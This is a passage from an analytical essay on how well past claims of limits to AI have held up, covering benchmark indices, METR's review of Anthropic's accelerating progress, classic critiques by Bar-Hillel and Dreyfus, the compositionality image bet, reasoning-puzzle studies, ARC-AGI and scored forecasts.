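DeepSeek's experiment is also evidence against the view that the additions produced most of the progress. R1-Zero used no code interpreter when it answered. A conventional program checked its answers during training, and Marcus could fairly call that program symbolic, but the training improved the neural network's own reasoning. If any contact with ordinary software makes a system a hybrid, almost every useful AI system is one, and the claim that hybrids would succeed becomes very hard to refute.

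In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus also claims that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "and it hasn't". His evidence is that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that there is a new architecture that would be as large an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. That bet is compatible with scaling still working, since someone can expect a better design without thinking that the current one is exhausted. The claim about AGI is much harder to disprove than the one in the 2022 title, because no improvement short of AGI can count against it.

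Marcus's view has held up fairly well as a claim about the design limits of pre-training alone. But that claim gives no reason to expect AI as a whole to slow down, because developers could supplement pre-training with other things, and did.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Testing for an overall plateau requires a measure that doesn't run out. Most benchmarks do, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch therefore combines dozens of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model of capability *C* gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

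score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores at once. Models from different years can share a scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 140 would score 27 per cent, one at 150 would score 50, and one at 170 would score 88. A model at 200 would score over 99 per cent, so further improvement would barely raise its score. Anyone who looked only at this benchmark would see a plateau, even if models were improving quickly on harder ones.

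Epoch fixed the arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and 150 to GPT-5. The table gives Epoch's values for some leading models.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

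The best score was 167 by September 2026. It would have stayed near 142 if it had plateaued in late 2024, when the disappointing reports appeared, or near 150 if it had plateaued with GPT-5, so forecasts of either plateau would have failed. The rates in the last column depend on which models the table includes. Using all the record-holders, Epoch estimates a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly double the earlier rate, and 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

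The index is better evidence against a plateau than for an acceleration. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale would not change whether the index is rising or flat. But whether it is rising twice as fast as before depends on whether a one-point gain near 160 represents as much progress as one near 130, and no evidence outside the index's formula establishes that. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, so the doubts about real work that Naam raises in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* apply to it too. AI's performance on such work could in principle plateau while the index rises, though OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show no plateau.

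### METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI100 report

Two reports from November 2026 seem to conflict. On 5 November METR, which produces the time-horizon chart, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 10 November the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported that scaling was running into limits.

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae (2026). It had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data, surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI. Todd's best guess is that this version contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps) and less advanced mathematics than Epoch's. On this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with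 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, a pace that doubled with AI's help would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without it.

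This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi, a blogger who quotes METR's findings at length, notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Their scores raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. The difference between public and internal models may also explain why Epoch's public index shows no doubling over the same period.

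METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. It also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

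Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. But METR takes no payment for its work, and it also criticised the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its judgment that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration".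 The finding of some acceleration seems reasonably solid, but accepting the exact factor and its causes largely requires trusting METR.

The AI100 panel reports every five years on the whole field of AI. The 2026 panel had 12 members, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), its first conclusion is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting constraints on data and computation, so the frontier is moving towards reasoning and computation at the time of answering. Constantin adds that the panel considers computing for the leading models too expensive and expects developers to turn next to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

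The panel did not forecast a plateau. Its last conclusion is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise people just as much. Constantin's headline, that scaling is "running out of road", is accurate about the method but could easily mislead readers about the field. The panel was also aware of past underestimates. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, includes the question of why the field's own experts had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

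The two reports are compatible on the pace of progress. The panel described a limit on one way of improving models, while METR measured how fast one company's models were improving by all methods combined. METR also found that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration, which fits the panel's view that advances now come from other sources. This finding does not show that scaling has stopped helping, because computation could have kept growing at its usual rate and contributing as much as before.

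METR and the panel disagree more about how soon shortages will matter. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, computation or algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, whereas the panel said data and computation were already in short supply. Both can be right if the shortages make progress more expensive without stopping it, or if they affect universities and smaller companies more than Anthropic. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in its conclusion. Its analysis of them is among the parts that Anthropic removed, so outsiders will have to judge it by how fast the company's models improve up to the autumn of 2027.

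## Tasks that machines were said to be unable to do

A claim that shortages will slow AI is hard to test because people can dispute how to measure progress in a whole field. A claim that machines cannot do a particular task is easier to test, since anyone can try a later system on it. But critics usually pick a task because they think it requires a broader ability, such as understanding or reasoning, and a machine's success at the task may not show whether it has that ability.

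### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation and became its best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a program translating into a language with separate words for the two has to choose between them. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly, though English readers do so without thinking.

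Bar-Hillel was responding to the mathematician Warren Weaver, who suggested in 1949 that looking at enough of the neighbouring words would settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel argued that this was true only for intelligent readers. John's story gives no sizes, but readers choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen. A program that relied on word associations would also fail on "The inkstand was in the pen", because inkstands usually go with writing pens.

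Colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called chimerical. People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel admitted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for building one.

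That admission undercuts the word "imaginable". Bar-Hillel's evidence supports a claim about the present, since nobody in 1960 knew how to write such a program, but his conclusions go further and vary in strength. He says in one place that fully automatic translation of high quality is out of the question "for the foreseeable future", and in another that a few per cent of the work will remain beyond "every conceivable effort". Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim that the quality of such translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

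Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that people would have to supply it as an encyclopedia. Language models bypassed this limit by picking up a great deal of that knowledge as they learned to predict text. This partly vindicates Weaver, because the models learn about the sizes of boxes and pens from which words appear together.

A current language model will normally choose the playpen, but this is weak evidence that it can resolve such ambiguities, because the example has appeared in textbooks for decades. Bar-Hillel himself wrote that a program could handle his sentence through an ad hoc procedure that would fail on the next example. New sentences of the same type are a better test. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, consists of such sentences. One says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine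 has to say which object is too big. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models had passed 90 per cent accuracy by 2019. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) tested language models on translating sentences with ambiguous words. The models matched or beat leading translation systems in four of five language pairs.

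These results refute the claim about the pen, but Bar-Hillel's larger claim concerned translation as good as a qualified human's. He warned that the last part of the work would be much harder than the first. A program that reduces the possible readings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 seems almost finished, yet four words may still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81). The title of the 2024 report on the field's main annual competition gives a similar warning that machine translation "is not solved yet". Bar-Hillel advised letting a machine produce a draft and a person correct it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he considered this attainable in the near future, and many professional translators now work this way.

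### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, compared such predictions with the results. He reported that no chess program yet played even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one in 1960.

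Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, began writing a much better program the following year. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Mac Hack*, his Mac Hack VI was the first program to play in human tournaments and receive a chess rating. Dreyfus agreed to play it in 1967 and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), a blog post with the moves, notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

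Seymour Papert of MIT, co-author of *Perceptrons*, attacked Dreyfus in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Its section "Computers Can't Play Chess" is followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus replied to his critics that he had described the programs of 1965 and predicted nothing about later ones.

Dreyfus was right about chess. His remark described what programs could not do in 1965, so only a program that already played amateur chess that year could have refuted it, and Mac Hack did not yet exist. Later retellings changed the claim. Dreyfus had cited a child who beat one program, but *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, has him asserting that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old.

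But the same paper makes a much broader claim, that the design of digital computers would limit their future progress. Dreyfus was challenging the belief that any cognitive performance could be written as a program and run on a digital computer. He argued that this approach left out three human abilities: noticing what matters without examining everything ("fringe consciousness"), telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that two of them required these abilities. Significant progress on those two, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

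Dreyfus applied this argument to chess. He thought that good players home in on a promising part of the board without counting out every move, and that programs without this ability would eventually run into trouble. He left open how far they could get before then. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was a digital computer with nothing like fringe consciousness, so any limit for such machines at chess is above the best human play.

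The rest of the argument has a mixed record. Neural networks now handle ambiguous language well on digital computers, which counts against the claim that this required a different sort of machine. But they succeed by learning from examples. Dreyfus mainly attacked the approach in which people write down the rules of intelligent behaviour, and that approach was never nearly as successful. In 2007 he said he had won because the other side had given up. That is a reasonable verdict on rule-based AI, but not on everything he wrote in 1965.

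### The bet on image generators

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which appeared in 2022, drew attractive pictures but often failed at compositionality, the ability to put parts together in the relationship a sentence describes. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander predicted that slightly better models would solve most of these problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that systems like DALL-E 2 were limited by their design because they lacked an internal model of the world. He wrote that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with all human mental abilities.

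They turned the disagreement into a $100 bet, which Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* describes. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts, which each named a style and a scene:

- stained glass: a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
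- digital art: a desert, which a child crosses on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: outer space, where an astronaut holds a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a cathedral, where a farmer holds a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle disagreements.

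That September, Alexander announced that he had already won the bet with images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, though he had to accept a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Google's Parti model got two prompts right and produced a correct picture for a third on its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

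Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, because the object near its tail might have been a globe rather than a bell. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, and nobody mentioned a bell on a tail. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait. The table gives the later results, mostly from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

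| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a user of the forum LessWrong |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* used only four images per prompt. GPT-4o did even better, getting every prompt right on the first attempt.

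Forecasters were too optimistic about when the bet would be won. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90 per cent for a win during 2023. A win had to satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, who was a strict judge. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected a win by 2025, but doubted that five fairly simple prompts were a good measure of image understanding.

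Gary Marcus raised the same doubt after the result in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but objected to his claim that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models.

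Alexander had reported a similar failure himself. GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome the problem by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt.

Later models have done better. Willison (2026) reproduced a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as the example in the title of a 2022 essay on the failures of image generators. The picture does not settle his prediction for 2027, because it is only one example and the horse and astronaut had become as well known as the prompts in the bet.

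### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 by six researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves *n* − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves.

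The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves; River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat without leaving an actor among rival agents; and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the lists. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

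Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which was seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Results also varied greatly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. They cautiously inferred a limit of the design from the models' present failures, concluding that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

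*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and raised three objections. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. First, the solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves at about ten tokens each, so writing it out would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the allowance. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet Apple's program had scored these cases as failures. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures.

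Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. But they pointed out, as Lawsen had, that the models' performance collapsed on much smaller puzzles. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the first error usually came around move 40 of 255. Most of the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token, but succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time with normal sampling, so randomness had helped.

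Output length therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight disks. Small errors that add up are a better explanation, because the number of moves doubles with each added disk. R1's 18.2 per cent success rate at eight disks corresponds to an error rate of about 0.67 per cent per move. The table shows what LeCun's formula predicts for this error rate and for one a tenth as large.

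| Disks | Moves | Success at 0.67% errors per move | Success at 0.067% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 84% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 71% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 6% |

At the higher error rate, accuracy on the whole puzzle drops from 43 to 3 per cent between seven and nine disks, even though the model is no worse at any single move. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth delays the drop by only about three disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with ten disks labelled in random order, so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as expected if random errors accumulate.

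This explanation doesn't account for why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. The explanation also doesn't account for why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

Later models still collapse on larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argued that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to models using shallow rules of thumb. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies together the chances of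 getting each move right, predicts an abrupt collapse for any reasoner that makes occasional mistakes, probably including a person working without notes.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, directly measured the effect of tools on a different task. A hidden function combines a series of terms, each of which depends on three of 12 variables. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 input-output examples, and has to find the next term. This requires calculating what the known terms contribute to each example and cancelling it. At a depth of *g* = 127, about half the known terms are active in each example, so this takes roughly 2,000 small calculations. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5 per cent of the time.

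| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Running the code was essential. In a further experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two small models solve one step with code, then left the working program in view but stopped them from running it on the next step. Their accuracy on that step was at most 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing.

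Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning, and they compared a program to a calculator in a mathematics exam. That choice is legitimate, but it means their limit applies to a model working alone in one continuous text. People can bypass this limit even without a program that computes the solution. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had several copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It had been given the strategy in advance, so the result concerns accurate execution rather than finding a solution.

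### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, consist of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The best AI systems scored under 5 per cent at first. In July 2025 Marcus cited these low scores as further evidence that AI had not mastered compositionality. By February 2026 the record was almost 85 per cent, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

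ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and uses small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People can solve every game. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, it is the square of the ratio of the actions a capable person needed to the actions the AI took, so an AI that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

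The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent at release, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores, 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model what is on the screen, returns the model's actions to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. A game can last for hundreds of actions, and a model that loses track of what it has learned wastes moves by repeating its experiments. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model. The other harness allowed features that OpenAI had designed to manage a long history. The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare models, while OpenAI said that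 Astra "saturates" the test.

The lower score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, and the higher score shows what OpenAI's complete system can do. The higher score disproves the claim that AI systems can't play these games at a human level, but the lower one shows that Astra needs special help to do so. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and neither score would establish that, since the test covers only one type of task.

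The low scores at release are also less informative than they look. The designers chose tasks on which existing models did badly, so almost any new version was bound to start low. Those scores show that models failed at the time, but how quickly later models improve is better evidence about limits. Scores on both tests rose from near zero to high within a year.

### What makes a test fair

A prediction has to be worded precisely enough for opponents to agree on the result. "A bell on its tail" seemed clear, but raters split evenly on whether a llama had one. "Amateur chess" could mean anything from a beginner's play to a strong club player's, and Dreyfus placed himself near the bottom of that range. It helps to use judges who don't know whose prediction is at stake, as Surge did, or to have both sides choose a judge in advance.

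A claim about the future also needs a deadline. Bar-Hillel's "foreseeable future" had no end date. Because the bet had a fixed date, Alexander could recover from claiming victory too early, and Vitor could lose without further argument. Marcus's prediction for 2027 has a date but doesn't define an easy counterexample. If he finds one after an hour of searching, the two sides could still disagree about whether he was right.

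Test items should be new to the system. The bet would have been a better test if Gwern had written five similar prompts on the final day. ARC Prize keeps its scored tasks private, and Koplow and colleagues generate their functions at random. The items must also be solvable, and this should have been checked before River Crossing was scored.

Both sides need to state the set-up beforehand, including the tools, the output limit and the surrounding software. Letting the model run code raised accuracy from 3 per cent to nearly 100 in one experiment, and changing the surrounding software added 37 points in another. Both gains are larger than the usual difference between competing models.

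A single success or failure means little without a success rate. Suppose that a model draws a certain scene correctly 20 per cent of the time. It has a 41 per cent chance of failing four times in a row, as GPT-4o did on Marcus's stage scene, but an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one of ten images right, which is what the bet required. A critic and an optimist could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same model. Even if a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

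People can change the claim after a test even when the rules were clear. Alexander generalized from five prompts to the mastery of compositionality. Papert's joke treated a 1967 game as if it could refute a report about 1965. Lawsen replaced a list of moves with a program that prints them, which tests whether a model knows the method but not whether it can carry it out. A critic can change the claim in the other direction by saying, after a machine succeeds, that the task never required real understanding. The new claims may be worth testing, but a critic who said a task required understanding and now says a machine has done it without any has admitted that the original claim was wrong.

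Current systems still fail some clearly defined tests. Some of the clearest failures occurred when Koplow and colleagues tested models without tools. Those failures disappear when the model can run code, and both developers have since released newer models. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, but a different harness almost eliminates the shortfall. OpenAI's agents still fail most of the company's longer research tasks, and models have yet to design an AI evaluation that METR finds useful. Nobody has reported a similar remedy for these last two failures.

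## Surveys and scored forecasts of AI progress

Tests show what existing AI systems can do. To predict what later systems will do, people often survey experts, or ask forecasters for the probability that something will happen by a given date and score their answers afterwards. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's results on benchmarks, but forecasts of when new technologies would reach everyday life have more often been too early.

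### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of their field. It also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

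Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a judgment on large language models, although the question covered all current approaches. It also treated the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents could choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so probably well under 475 people answered the question on AGI.

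The answers reflect belief in a design limit. A respondent who was certain that AGI will arrive could still call scaling unlikely to produce it if she thought AGI needed a new idea. Many respondents seem to have had an older idea in mind, symbolic methods. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that these methods would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. The panel wrote that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform as well as people.

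The survey's 76 per cent figure is a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will fail. Every respondent could have answered "unlikely" while putting the chance of success at 30 per cent.

These answers would be hard to score because the question as reported has no deadline and "current approaches" is vague. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments, has the same difficulty with "current methods". It defines them as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", a definition it describes as imprecise. By March 2025 developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and were letting models run code. If much more of both produced AGI, people who had answered "unlikely" could say that it had taken more than scaling, and their opponents could reply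 that both were already current approaches in 2025.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

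By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress: the MATH benchmark, on which earlier forecasts had also been far too low; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects; QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts; and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

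| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence about the superforecasters' skill, because about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen. Four events that were all given low probabilities provide stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If all four depended only on how quickly language models improved, they would provide about as much evidence as one question, which favours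 the experts by a factor of only two to four. The lower estimate is probably nearer the truth, since similar models and training methods produced all four results.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect faster change, although the experts on the two subjects were probably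 mostly different people.

Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, but they would not have predicted the end of rising clock speeds.

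### Two sets of forecasts from 2026

The institute has since set up a panel that regularly forecasts AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

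Combining the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The 20 per cent chance of no agreement by 2100 has to cover slow progress, a deliberate halt and disputes about the definition, as well as the possibility that AGI cannot be built, so the typical expert on this panel can't consider impossibility likely. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of progress.

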